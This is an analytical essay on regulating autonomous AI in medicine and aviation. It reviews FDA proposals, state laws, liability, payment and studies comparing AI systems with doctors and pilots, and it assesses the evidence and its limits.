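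In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on this problem. The agency is considering a "competency-based approach" similar to how doctors are evaluated, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The trade publication MedTech Dive says the idea draws on doctors' exams, supervision and public reporting. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) explains that the FDA might compare a device with average clinicians and watch for changes in its performance after launch.

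The FDA would regulate a device more strictly the more it does by itself and the more harm a mistake could cause. A program that only displays a risk score would face fewer requirements than one that acts on the score. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that devices for patients may need tighter controls than devices for clinicians, because patients are less likely to spot errors.

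A device that matched the average clinician would still be worse than many clinicians. Matching the average is therefore a suitable standard for licensing a device if patients can still choose a clinician, but a bad standard for banning clinicians from practice.

The paper is far from being a rule. The FDA says in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper isn't even draft guidance, and that it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do any of this. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, including some about AI agents. The public had until October 19 to comment. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the paper was a step in the right direction and an "open acknowledgement that this is a totally different beast."

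### Tasks that the law reserves for people

Some legislatures have reserved particular tasks for people, however well a machine does them. An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but they may not let it counsel clients or make therapeutic decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

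California's law on health insurance, in force since January 2025, is narrower. An insurer may use AI to approve treatment, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or reduce it on the ground that the patient doesn't need it. Since July 2026 Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review such refusals personally.

The California rule makes sense even if the AI is accurate. An insurer saves money whenever it denies coverage for a treatment, so it has a motive to buy software that leads to too many denials. Bergman, who wants to license AI for clinical work, calls California's law a good example of what states should do.

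Illinois's law is harder to defend, because a therapy AI that passed every test would still be illegal. Many people can't find or afford a therapist, and some will confide in a general chatbot that no regulator has assessed. The best defence is that an AI's skill at therapy is much harder to test than its skill at renewing prescriptions, and a mistake with a suicidal client can't be undone. That would justify a ban until somebody develops a good test, after which Illinois could license therapy AIs instead.

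According to Holland & Knight, about 40 states have passed laws on how far clinicians may use AI in care. A president can't override such laws by executive order alone, as Bergman points out, but Congress can. Bergman's plan would let the states decide which tasks an AI may do, so Illinois could probably keep its ban.

### Who pays for mistakes, and who pays for care

Suppose Doctronic's AI renews a drug that a patient should have stopped taking, and the patient has a stroke. Utah has promised only that its licensing division won't penalise the company for letting AI authorise renewals. The patient can still sue, and Doctronic has agreed to cover any claims against the state agencies involved. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims themselves. They may not use their terms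 of service to disclaim responsibility for medical harm in general.

A licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, even when no physician has seen it. The office describes her as an accountable practitioner whose licensing standards are "untouched". But under the agreement with Doctronic, the licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, as long as she doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. This is fair to a physician who made no decision, but it removes much of the point of naming her, because a doctor who isn't risking her licence has less reason to refuse when her employer wants to approve more renewals.

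The JAMA plan would give the clinic that uses the AI "real responsibility", in Bergman's words. A clinic that skipped local testing would be an obvious target for a lawsuit, and it could protect itself by demanding that the developer promise to compensate it.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank that campaigns for autonomous medical AI, would be more generous to companies. Its paper *Unleashing Clinical AI* proposes limiting damages for harms such as pain and grief if a company follows the rules of a state trial programme. This would attract companies by making patients bear part of the cost of mistakes. A state could instead attract companies by paying for a fund to compensate injured patients.

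Paying for correct treatment is difficult too. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, sets doctors' fees according to the work, office costs and malpractice insurance that each visit requires. An AI system costs a lot to build, but each additional use costs very little. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on its system, plus ten cents a visit, and Medicare pays $50 a visit. The company roughly breaks even at 200,000 visits and makes about $90 million at two million. It would have a strong incentive to invite patients back for visits they don't need. Holland & Knight warn that paying for AI per service could increase use and spending without clearly improving health.

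A flat fee per patient would remove that incentive, but the company would then profit by providing too little care. Insurers face the same dilemma with human doctors, though a doctor's working day limits how many unnecessary visits she can provide.

In July 2026 Medicare's administrators proposed paying for 21 software services, such as reading heart tracings and checking retinal images for diabetic damage, under a new category called Software as a Medical Service. They also asked how to pay for AI-enabled care more broadly. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a group of conservative state legislators, would go much further and recognise autonomous AI as a new type of healthcare provider that states could pay.

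### Whether patients really have a choice

If both the doctor and the machine hold a licence, a patient knows that each meets a minimum standard but not which is better.

Utah requires Doctronic to tell users its name, that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain. The agreement doesn't require it to tell them how often the AI or a doctor would be wrong, so a patient who reads every word still wouldn't know which option was safer. A state that relies on choice should publish both error rates for each task, in terms an ordinary person can follow ("out of 1,000 people like you..."). Bergman's proposed exams and reviews could provide the figures for machines, but no comparable figures exist for most doctors.

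High prices can also leave people without a choice between a doctor and an AI. HealthDay reports that Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and its custom-mixed medicines about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. The app gives people who can't afford a dermatologist an option, which seems plainly good for acne. In rural Utah, where some counties have no primary care provider, the AI may be the only option.

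The danger is that insurers and governments will stop paying for the human alternative. If an insurer covers only the AI, patients who can't afford a doctor themselves lose the choice the law gives them. The harm depends on the task. If the AI diagnoses at least as well as the doctors available to poor patients, they lose attention and company but their health doesn't suffer. If it diagnoses less well, their health will be worse because they are poor. So insurers should be allowed to push patients towards a machine only for tasks on which good tests show it to be at least as good as the doctors those patients would otherwise see. For other tasks, insurers should offer the machine in addition to what they already cover.

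Choice works even less well in aviation, where the airline decides who or what flies the aircraft. Airlines could advertise whether a flight had two pilots, one or none, and some passengers would pay more for a pilot. But a family with one affordable flight home would have little choice, and people on the ground would have none. A regulator therefore has to decide for everyone whether each arrangement is safe enough.

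### Licensing the less safe option

Those who would bar people from a task can object that a state shouldn't license a doctor it knows to be more dangerous than an available machine. Patients take a licence to mean that someone has checked that the doctor is competent. The law also doesn't let a patient hire an unlicensed surgeon, even if she fully understands the risk, so the state already overrides consent when it thinks a practitioner is too dangerous.

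A licence sets only a minimum standard, though. Similarly, the FDA approves drugs that are safe and effective without requiring them to outperform every rival. The consent argument is stronger when the extra danger is small. Suppose that out of 10,000 patients, four would die if a machine treated them and six would die if a doctor did. Choosing the doctor adds a one in 5,000 chance of dying, and a patient who has known the doctor for 15 years might reasonably accept that risk.

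If 60 patients died under the doctor, the extra risk would be about one in 180. A medical board that found one surgeon's patients dying at 15 times the rate of her colleagues' similar patients would stop her from operating, whether or not her patients liked her. It is hard to see why a whole profession should be treated more leniently than one surgeon. Leaving people a choice is therefore reasonable while the gap between doctors and machines is modest and patients know about it, but a large enough gap would justify barring doctors from that task.

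The argument from competition applies even to patients who have no preference for a human doctor. If the law barred doctors from diagnosing, patients would depend on whichever companies held licences, and those companies could raise prices or let quality slip. Doctors who still practised would give patients an alternative. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would have states declare that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. The same principle should apply to AI companies once they are the incumbents, since a ban on doctors would protect them from competition.

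But competition improves quality only if buyers can see it, and letting patients choose makes quality harder to measure. Suppose people with simple complaints go to the machine and people with several illnesses go to a doctor. The doctors' patients will die more often even if the doctors are better. A state that barred the doctors because of their patients' higher death rate would be punishing them for treating sicker people.

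## Whether AI is better than doctors: what the tests show

Researchers can avoid that problem by giving doctors and a machine the same patients. Four recent studies did this, and the machine scored higher in all of them. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, an AI agent that works through emergency cases in a simulated hospital records system. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), Google's chatbot AMIE managed patients over several visits. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients. Microsoft's MAI-DxO was tested on difficult cases from a medical journal, and *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) reports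 the system's first results.

| Study | Cases | Doctors | Measure | AI | Doctors' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA, Ferber and colleagues | 311 real emergency admissions, with a chatbot playing the patient | Four board-certified doctors in Germany | Right diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| AMIE, Liévin and colleagues | 100 invented patients, played by actors | 21 primary care physicians | Appropriate plan at first visit | 95% | 72% |
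| o1, Brodeur and colleagues | Records of 76 emergency patients | Two attending physicians | Right or nearly right diagnosis listed on arrival | 67.1% | 50.0% and 55.3% |
| MAI-DxO, Carvalho and colleagues | 304 published cases | 21 physicians, who saw only some of them | Right diagnosis | 85.5% | 20% |

Older tests gave different results. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* describes a meta-analysis of 83 studies by Takita and colleagues, in which AI was right 52.1% of the time on average. It was about as accurate as non-expert doctors and 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts.

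### Emergency patients in a simulated hospital

Ferber and colleagues took their cases from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. Every patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. A second chatbot played the patient, using the medical history in the record. MIRA questioned it, ordered examinations, blood tests and scans, read the results, and chose a diagnosis and treatment. The doctors did the same, with the same tests available, on a screen that resembled hospital software.

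Published figures for this study vary because they cover different patients and doctors. MIRA was right in 88.9% of all 574 cases, and in 87.8% of the 311 that doctors also worked through. The four board-certified doctors, who had 7 to 11 years' experience, got 78.1% of those 311 right. A second group of four residents and two specialists got 71.1%. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.6% for the board-certified doctors, apparently because it leaves out 21 patients with pancreatic cancer.

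MIRA's lead over the board-certified doctors is large, at about 30 patients in 311. But four doctors are a small sample, and each saw only a quarter of the cases. One low scorer could pull down the average. If three scored 82% and the fourth 66%, it would be 78%. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee had asked for a comparison with emergency medicine specialists. Ferber and colleagues responded to such criticism by adding the board-certified group, but those doctors worked in Germany, which has no separate emergency medicine specialty.

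The choice of cases matters more than the choice of doctors. Ferber and colleagues included only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched their discharge diagnosis. This was reasonable, because they wanted cases solvable with the first day's information. But it means the doctors who treated these patients had already got the diagnosis more or less right. The study therefore can't show how often MIRA would catch diagnoses that emergency doctors miss, which is where a better machine would probably save the most lives.

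It is also strange that experienced doctors failed on more than a fifth of these cases. Some of their mistakes probably came from the simulation, because doctors who are used to seeing whether a patient is grey and sweating had to type questions to a chatbot instead. Another referee complained that the task was "optimized for an AI agent not a human."

MIRA didn't examine anyone, either. When it requested a physical examination, the system returned what a doctor in Boston had found by pressing on the patient's abdomen. A hospital that replaced its doctors with MIRA would still need someone who could examine patients well.

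MIRA did fairly well at treatment decisions. A doctor checked its prescriptions for 56 patients and found no dangerous drug interactions and no doses unsuitable for weak kidneys. In a separate test on 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and lung clots, a modified version admitted every patient who needed a hospital bed. It also admitted nine of the 42 patients who could have gone home, a mistake that is safe for the patient but takes up beds that a crowded hospital needs.

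MIRA runs on GPT-4o and o1-preview, both now old. Bao and colleagues tested a later version with three newer models on 546 admissions, and it got between 86.1% and 91.7% right. Accuracy varied widely between diseases. With every model, it recognised appendicitis at least 98% of the time, but pneumonia at most 53% of the time. It did worst on subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours, which it recognised at most 40% of the time. There were only seven such patients and no doctors attempted their cases, so doctors might have done no better. Still, anyone who wanted to bar doctors from emergency diagnosis because of the average would need to know how much accuracy varies by disease.

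### Treatment over several visits

AMIE's test covered the care that follows diagnosis. Actors played 100 invented patients, and each patient had three consultations by text message with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care physicians based in Canada and India. AMIE and the doctors could all use British clinical guidelines, and the doctors could study them for as long as they liked after each consultation. Three specialists then rated every care plan without knowing who had written it.

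The specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate at 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the doctors. AMIE led by 16 or 17 percentage points at the later visits. Its advantage was largest in precision, which means naming the antibiotic, the dose and the number of days. The specialists found AMIE's treatments precise enough at least 95% of the time at each visit, compared with 62% to 67% for the doctors.

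The specialists rated AMIE's choice of treatment appropriate much more often than the doctors', and at the third visit they found 98% of its plans free of significant errors, against 89% of the doctors' plans. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics quoted in The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, says that many of the reported advantages came from "precision and completeness of plans" rather than from clear differences in clinical correctness. She is partly right, because a doctor who writes "antibiotics, review in a week" may know which drug to prescribe.

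The scoring favours anyone who follows guidelines closely. Liévin and colleagues built the scenarios around guidelines so that each would have a definite answer, and they acknowledge that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. Doing so is sometimes good medicine. An 88-year-old woman with five illnesses might feel much worse if her doctor followed the guidelines for all five, and the scoring could not credit a doctor who recognised this.

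The study's time scale was also unrealistic. Visits that were weeks or months apart in the story took place a day or two apart. Liévin and colleagues think this helped the doctors, who had less time to forget the patient. They conclude that AMIE is not ready for use in real care.

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) tested a later version of AMIE that talked to patients by video. It scored 0.74 for perception and examination, compared with 0.47 for primary care physicians on video and 0.41 for AMIE using text. This considerably weakens critics' earlier objection that AMIE could only handle text, but doesn't remove it, because the test left out parts of a physical examination. The patients were played by actors, who can imitate a limp or a wince but not a swollen liver, and a doctor can't feel for one over video.

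AMIE's main study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced several times. The age of the models in these studies is a reason to think current AI would do better on the same tests, though the tests would still differ from work in a clinic.

### Real patients, on paper

Brodeur and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary care, using real records as hospital staff had left them. Two attending physicians and the AI each listed possible diagnoses from what the record contained at three moments: when the patient arrived, after an emergency doctor's first assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and could seldom tell.

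Most of the study used o1-preview, but the emergency test in the 2024 preprint used its successor, o1. According to epocrates, the AI's list when patients arrived contained the right diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. That is 51 patients for the AI and 38 and 42 for the physicians, so a few different cases could change the margin noticeably.

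*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), a preprint that covered 79 patients, found that the AI's lead was largest when the least information was available. The AI beat the better physician by about 11 points when patients arrived, but by only four when they were admitted. AI might therefore be most useful at triage, where a nurse has a few minutes to decide who can wait.

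The preprint by Brodeur and colleagues had "superhuman" in its title, but the version published in *Science* did not, which was a sensible change. They had claimed superhuman performance in every experiment, and some of their results don't support this. On six diagnostic cases that had never been made public, the AI scored about 20 points more than doctors using ordinary references, but the difference could have been due to chance. In another set of cases, the AI didn't list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The AI may have had a real advantage that these experiments were too small to detect, but the results don't establish one.

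The AI's most striking lead was in deciding what to do next for patients in five written cases. Its median score was 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary references. However, five cases is a very small sample, and the doctors' answers came from an earlier study.

Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the emergency task was a second opinion, "not real-time decision-making or patient management." This matters because emergency doctors often have to act before they know the diagnosis, for example by giving oxygen and fluids to a collapsed patient. Brodeur and colleagues accept that emergency decisions are usually about who needs care first, where to send patients and what immediate treatment to give. They also acknowledge, according to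 EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, that doctors rely on scans and bedside assessment, which are still difficult for current systems.

### Puzzles from a medical journal

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, which uses a language model to imitate a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses and choose tests. The system, or a doctor, starts with a short summary of a case from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and has to ask a "gatekeeper" program for each further fact. Every visit and test adds to a bill. This is a better test than providing the complete case at the start, because deciding what to look for is a large part of diagnosis.

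This is the Microsoft system that Emanuel and his colleagues cite for its fourfold lead over physicians working from memory. When Fortune (2025) reported that lead, the research had not been peer-reviewed. A more modest claim accompanied the peer-reviewed study in October 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

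In the newer study, which used two sets of cases, MAI-DxO also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). One set seems to consist of emergency visits from the same Boston records that MIRA used, judging by Bao and colleagues' description. That would be an improvement on testing with journal cases alone, but both sets were still simulations.

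Journals print such cases because they are hard. A general practitioner who sees one patient like this a year and makes a referral to the right specialist has done the job well, even without naming the disease. The cases also don't show how a system handles people with nothing much wrong with them. A system that flagged a rare disease for every headache would score very well on these cases and send thousands of healthy people for scans. Microsoft wants tests on common, simpler cases before anyone uses MAI-DxO in clinics, according to The AI Track's *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO Outperforms Doctors in Diagnosing Complex Cases*.

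### From good answers to good care

None of the four studies followed patients to see whether they got better. Ranji thinks failing to check this has misled hospitals before. For decades they have measured whether staff do things that ought to help patients. He writes that some of these measures are associated with better health, but that hospitals adopted others on weak evidence. American hospitals, for example, once had to report how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Some doctors responded by giving antibiotics to people who turned out not to have pneumonia.

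A correct diagnosis is surely a better sign of good care than a fast antibiotic. But it helps only if it changes the treatment and the patient takes the new one. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis and corrects it after a scan the next day may do no harm, yet she would lose a point in most of these tests.

Whyte's principle that an AI practising alone should meet the same standards as human clinicians is fair, but it also limits what critics can demand of AI. No medical board requires new doctors to prove that they extend their patients' lives. If AI has to prove this, the fairest test is to compare it with doctors on the same outcomes, and the doctors might do worse.

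The oncologist Vinay Prasad has more sympathy for the essay by Emanuel and his colleagues. He thinks it is obviously possible that AI will make many decisions better than most doctors, and that doctors who overrule it will make care worse. He writes that patients need a human touch, but guesses that oncologists spend about 5% of their week on long talks about the end of life, which a nurse could often have instead. He also finds the authors' financial interests unremarkable for JAMA.

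Prasad dislikes the argument about the future because doctors can't use it to decide what to do in clinic tomorrow. That seems too dismissive, since students who start medical school this year may still be practising in the 2060s and somebody has to guess what their work will be.

A reply under Prasad's article makes the more damaging criticism that whenever a model beats doctors, a human expert has first written up the patient's case completely and accurately. Real records are full of errors, and the reply's writer recalls one that showed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. The writer also cites a 2025 experiment in *Communications Medicine*, in which AI models repeated or elaborated a planted false detail in 50% to 82% of their answers.

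MIRA's simulated patient gave answers that matched the written history about 99% of the time, whereas real patients forget which pills they take and leave out their drinking. The doctors in that study had the same simulated patient, so the comparison was fair within the limits of the simulation. But a messy record may mislead an AI more than a doctor, who can look at the patient and see that someone recorded as pregnant is a 70-year-old man.

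The criticism applies less to Brodeur and colleagues' emergency test, which used unedited records. But *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, quotes the team's own warning that existing tests may "overstate the performance of AI models" when real data are messy.

### When patients describe their own symptoms

An AI that works alone has to get its information from patients, and one large experiment suggests this can go badly. In February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on 1,298 people in Britain who each read a description of a medical problem and imagined having it. Participants had to say what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Three of the four groups could ask a chatbot, while the fourth used whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

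When the researchers gave the chatbots the full descriptions, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the group without chatbots.

The chatbots had the medical knowledge, but their conversations with people went wrong. People left out facts the chatbot needed. The chatbot often mentioned a relevant condition among several others, and people picked the wrong one. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words and received opposite advice about whether they needed emergency care.

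The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it better than someone working from a script. The chatbots, which included GPT-4o, were also older general-purpose models. A system designed to take a history can prompt patients for details they left out, as AMIE did with its actors. The experiment included no doctors, so it can't show how much better a doctor would have done. But it does show that a model given a complete written case can score nearly three times as high as the people it is supposed to help.

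The reply under Prasad's article gives a score of 56% for AMIE on 100 real patients, with a physician supervising every conversation. Without a figure for doctors who saw the same patients, this score isn't evidence that doctors are better, even though it looks poor compared with AMIE's results with actors.

### Insulin doses and eye tests

The best evidence that a machine improved patients' health comes from a small trial of a narrow task. Ashwin Nayak and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023 on 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a daily dose of insulin. Half used a voice assistant on a smart speaker at home that collected their blood sugar readings and gave instructions on how much insulin to take, following a plan their clinician had chosen. The other half had ordinary care.

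The typical patient with the assistant reached the best dose in 15 days, while the typical patient in ordinary care hadn't reached it when the trial ended after 56 days. By then, 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 without it.

Chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference that large. Controlled blood sugar is also much closer to a health outcome than a correct answer in a simulation, although patients ultimately care about avoiding blindness, kidney failure and heart attacks. But sixteen people per group are far too few to reveal rare harms, such as a dose that makes someone's blood sugar fall dangerously low.

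The assistant did better because it could adjust the insulin dose at home between appointments, using rules a clinician had set, not because it had better judgement than a doctor. The trial is therefore a good reason to give patients the assistant, but no reason to forbid doctors to adjust insulin, since a doctor who phoned every day might have done just as well. The assistant is valuable because almost no doctor can phone all her patients every day.

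Eye screening is similar. Risa Wolf and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2024 on 164 young people with diabetes, who need regular checks for damage to the retina. One group had an autonomous AI examine photographs of their eyes at the diabetes clinic, and the other group was referred to an eye specialist. Everybody in the AI group completed the check within six months, compared with 22% of the others. That difference matters because even an accurate specialist can't help patients who don't attend, but the trial didn't measure whether the extra checks saved anyone's sight.

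The evidence for broader tasks is weaker. The AI in the Kenyan trial advised clinicians rather than treating patients itself, so the fact that it didn't reduce treatment failure is only weak evidence against autonomous AI. According to Ranji, the improvement was in the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans, which may not make patients healthier. Utah's prescription programme involves real patients, but it has reported how often physicians agreed with the AI, not how its patients' health compared with that of patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions.

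### A trial that could settle it

Adjusting insulin is the only task here for which a machine has clearly beaten ordinary care on something close to a health outcome, and it did so under a clinician's plan. Autonomous eye screening has led to more people getting checked than referral has. For diagnosis in general, emergency care and the management of chronic disease, AI has beaten doctors in simulations and on written cases. Those results are a strong reason for hospitals to test it on real patients, but they don't yet justify barring anyone from those tasks.

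To test whether AI could take over minor urgent problems such as sore throats, back pain and urinary infections, a health service could randomly assign everyone who asked for an appointment either to an AI working alone or to the doctors they would normally see. The doctors would have their usual colleagues, references and time, and the AI could send people to a nurse for an examination. The results would have to include patients who typed badly or gave up halfway, because an AI that replaced doctors would have to serve them too.

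After three months, researchers who didn't know which patients had seen the AI would count deaths, unplanned hospital stays, serious illnesses found late and unnecessary treatments. At first, a doctor would need to watch for emergencies and intervene. The researchers should count each intervention as a failure of the AI, since otherwise the doctor's skill would improve its score.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 5% of patients did badly with doctors and 4% with the AI, the trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a fall in deaths from 100 to 75 per 100,000 patients, it would need about 220,000 in each group. A trial could therefore show fairly quickly whether an AI was better for most people, but regulators would have to watch for rare disasters long after the trial ended.

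The results should also show how much individual doctors differ, because an AI could outperform the average doctor but not the best ones, as with drivers. Google and Microsoft tested their own systems in the studies above, which is another reason for outsiders to run the trial.

By the time researchers publish a two-year trial, the company will probably have replaced the model they tested, as happened with MIRA and AMIE. The health service could keep sending a small, randomly chosen share of patients to doctors, so that each new version can be compared with doctors in the same way. This would work only if the law still allowed doctors to practise.

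## Whether aircraft would be safer without pilots

No airline could run a trial like that today, because no airliner carries passengers without pilots. But the autopilot already does most of the steering. On a typical flight, the crew switches it on soon after take-off and takes over again shortly before landing. Whether aircraft would be safer without pilots depends on how often pilots prevent crashes compared with how often they cause them.

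### What the machines do and what the pilots do

An autopilot flies the aircraft to targets the pilots set. If they choose 35,000 feet, it compares that with the measured altitude and moves the control surfaces until the two match. It can also follow a whole route the crew has entered into a computer, while another system sets the engine power.

Autoland flies the aircraft down to the runway. It follows radio beams from the airport to stay on the centreline and the right slope, and measures the aircraft's height to time the touchdown. Pilots still make most landings by hand and use autoland mainly in fog. It needs suitable equipment on the ground and has wind limits.

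Flight-envelope protection restricts what pilots can make the aircraft do. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. If the pilot of a modern Airbus pulls the stick all the way back, the computers normally raise the nose only as far as is safe. Boeing's designs generally resist such a command but let the pilot override them.

One pilot flies or manages the autopilot, while the other talks to controllers, watches the instruments and checks the first pilot's work. Much of their work is changing plans. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj explain in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (2023) that nearly every flight needs adjustments, such as a new route or runway. A crew that hears of delays ahead may work out early how long its spare fuel would last. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial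 Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, of which only 12.4% kept fully to the published arrival route. Nobody knows how many of the deviations made flights safer, but software that replaced pilots would need to be able to depart from the published route.

Nearly all the automation in airliners is conventional software. Engineers write down what it should do in each situation, and regulators can check the code against those requirements. A learned AI system gets its behaviour from examples instead, so nobody writes its rules or can list every case in which it will fail. Sarter and colleagues describe an image-recognition network that mistook an apple for an iPod after somebody stuck an "iPod" label on it. An aircraft that found runways by camera could make an equally odd mistake. Conventional software's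 weakness is that it has no good response to situations its engineers didn't foresee. The long record of reliable autopilots is therefore poor evidence about learned AI, and a chatbot's success at diagnosis is no evidence about autopilots.

AVweb's *Can A Computer Think Like A Pilot?* expects machines to replace pilots. It argues that airline flying is regimented, that machines are more consistent than people, and that people have crashed many aircraft that had nothing wrong with them. It also cites a contest in which an AI beat an F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The consistency argument is good for the routine parts of a flight. The dogfights are weaker evidence, because a program that loses a simulated dogfight can try again, but an airliner's software has to be right the first time an engine explodes.

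### Aircraft that land themselves

In tests that Airbus finished in 2020, an A350 taxied, took off and landed automatically, using cameras and image recognition instead of the airport's radio beams. The British aviation magazine FLYER reports that the two pilots' hands hovered over the controls. A later Airbus project, Dragonfly, tested automatic diversion and landing for when the crew could no longer fly. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that such projects may remain at the research stage for years because they lack regulatory support.

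Cargo companies may be the first to fly without pilots on board, because their flights carry no passengers. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small aircraft popular for freight, with nobody on board. A pilot supervised it from the ground, so a human was still on the loop. For people living under the flight path, a cargo aircraft poses the same risk as a passenger aircraft.

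Garmin already sells a system, Autoland, that can land small aircraft without a pilot in an emergency. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it starts automatically if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It selects an airport, flies there, broadcasts the planned landing by radio, lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). A twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, Autoland took over, and the aircraft landed safely at an airport near Denver.

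The system sent controllers a message that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were fine. They had left it on because they faced mountains, cloud and ice and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. Their company also said that they couldn't keep some of the system's functions and take back the others. They were ready to fly by hand if it went wrong. Controllers held other aircraft back and closed the airport, which is sensible in a rare emergency but wouldn't work for every arrival at a busy hub. The landing is good evidence that the system can rescue people whose pilot has collapsed, but much weaker evidence that it could replace pilots on ordinary flights.

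### One pilot in the cockpit

Manufacturers have proposed the smaller step of leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise on long flights. Airlines now carry three or four pilots on these flights so that two can always be at the controls while the others rest. Under the proposal, two might be enough for the whole flight. In 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on such a plan for the A350. Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and that better systems, new procedures and training can make up for the missing pilot.

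The pilots' union ALPA demands two pilots on the flight deck at all times, which would rule out pilotless aircraft. The international federation IFALPA told the UN's aviation agency that automation cannot replace the second pilot without compromising safety. Airlines have their own interest in the outcome, since flying with fewer pilots would save them wages.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace institutes to study the risks of flying with one pilot during the cruise ("eMCO") or for the whole flight ("SiPO"). *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a literature review, a survey of pilots, interviews with manufacturers and two sets of experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. The researchers assumed that one pilot would be away from the controls for about 150 minutes at a time,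 including the time needed to wake up and be briefed. European guidance already allows one pilot to nap in the cockpit, but for no more than 45 minutes.

Some of the results favoured the manufacturers. Pilots who flew alone in the A320 simulator found the workload comfortable but boring. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as on a normal flight, although few pilots took part and some found it hard to work as a team again.

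The problems arose mostly from things a second pilot does just by being there:

- **Noticing illness.** In an earlier simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. The sensors that the researchers examined were slower and less accurate, especially when the pilot was confused rather than unconscious.
- **Catching mistakes.** During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected this once the other pilot came back.
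- **Helping at once.** People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. Most pilots in the experiments had trouble sticking to a fixed recovery period before they helped, and several thought it unrealistic in a real emergency.
- **Covering for a toilet break.** The lone pilot has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that single-pilot cruise is as safe as cruise with two pilots, which is different from showing that it is more dangerous. They couldn't judge whether several systems meant to support a lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers hadn't given them the details. The burden of proof still seems to belong with those who want to change a very safe arrangement, since they also hold the missing evidence.

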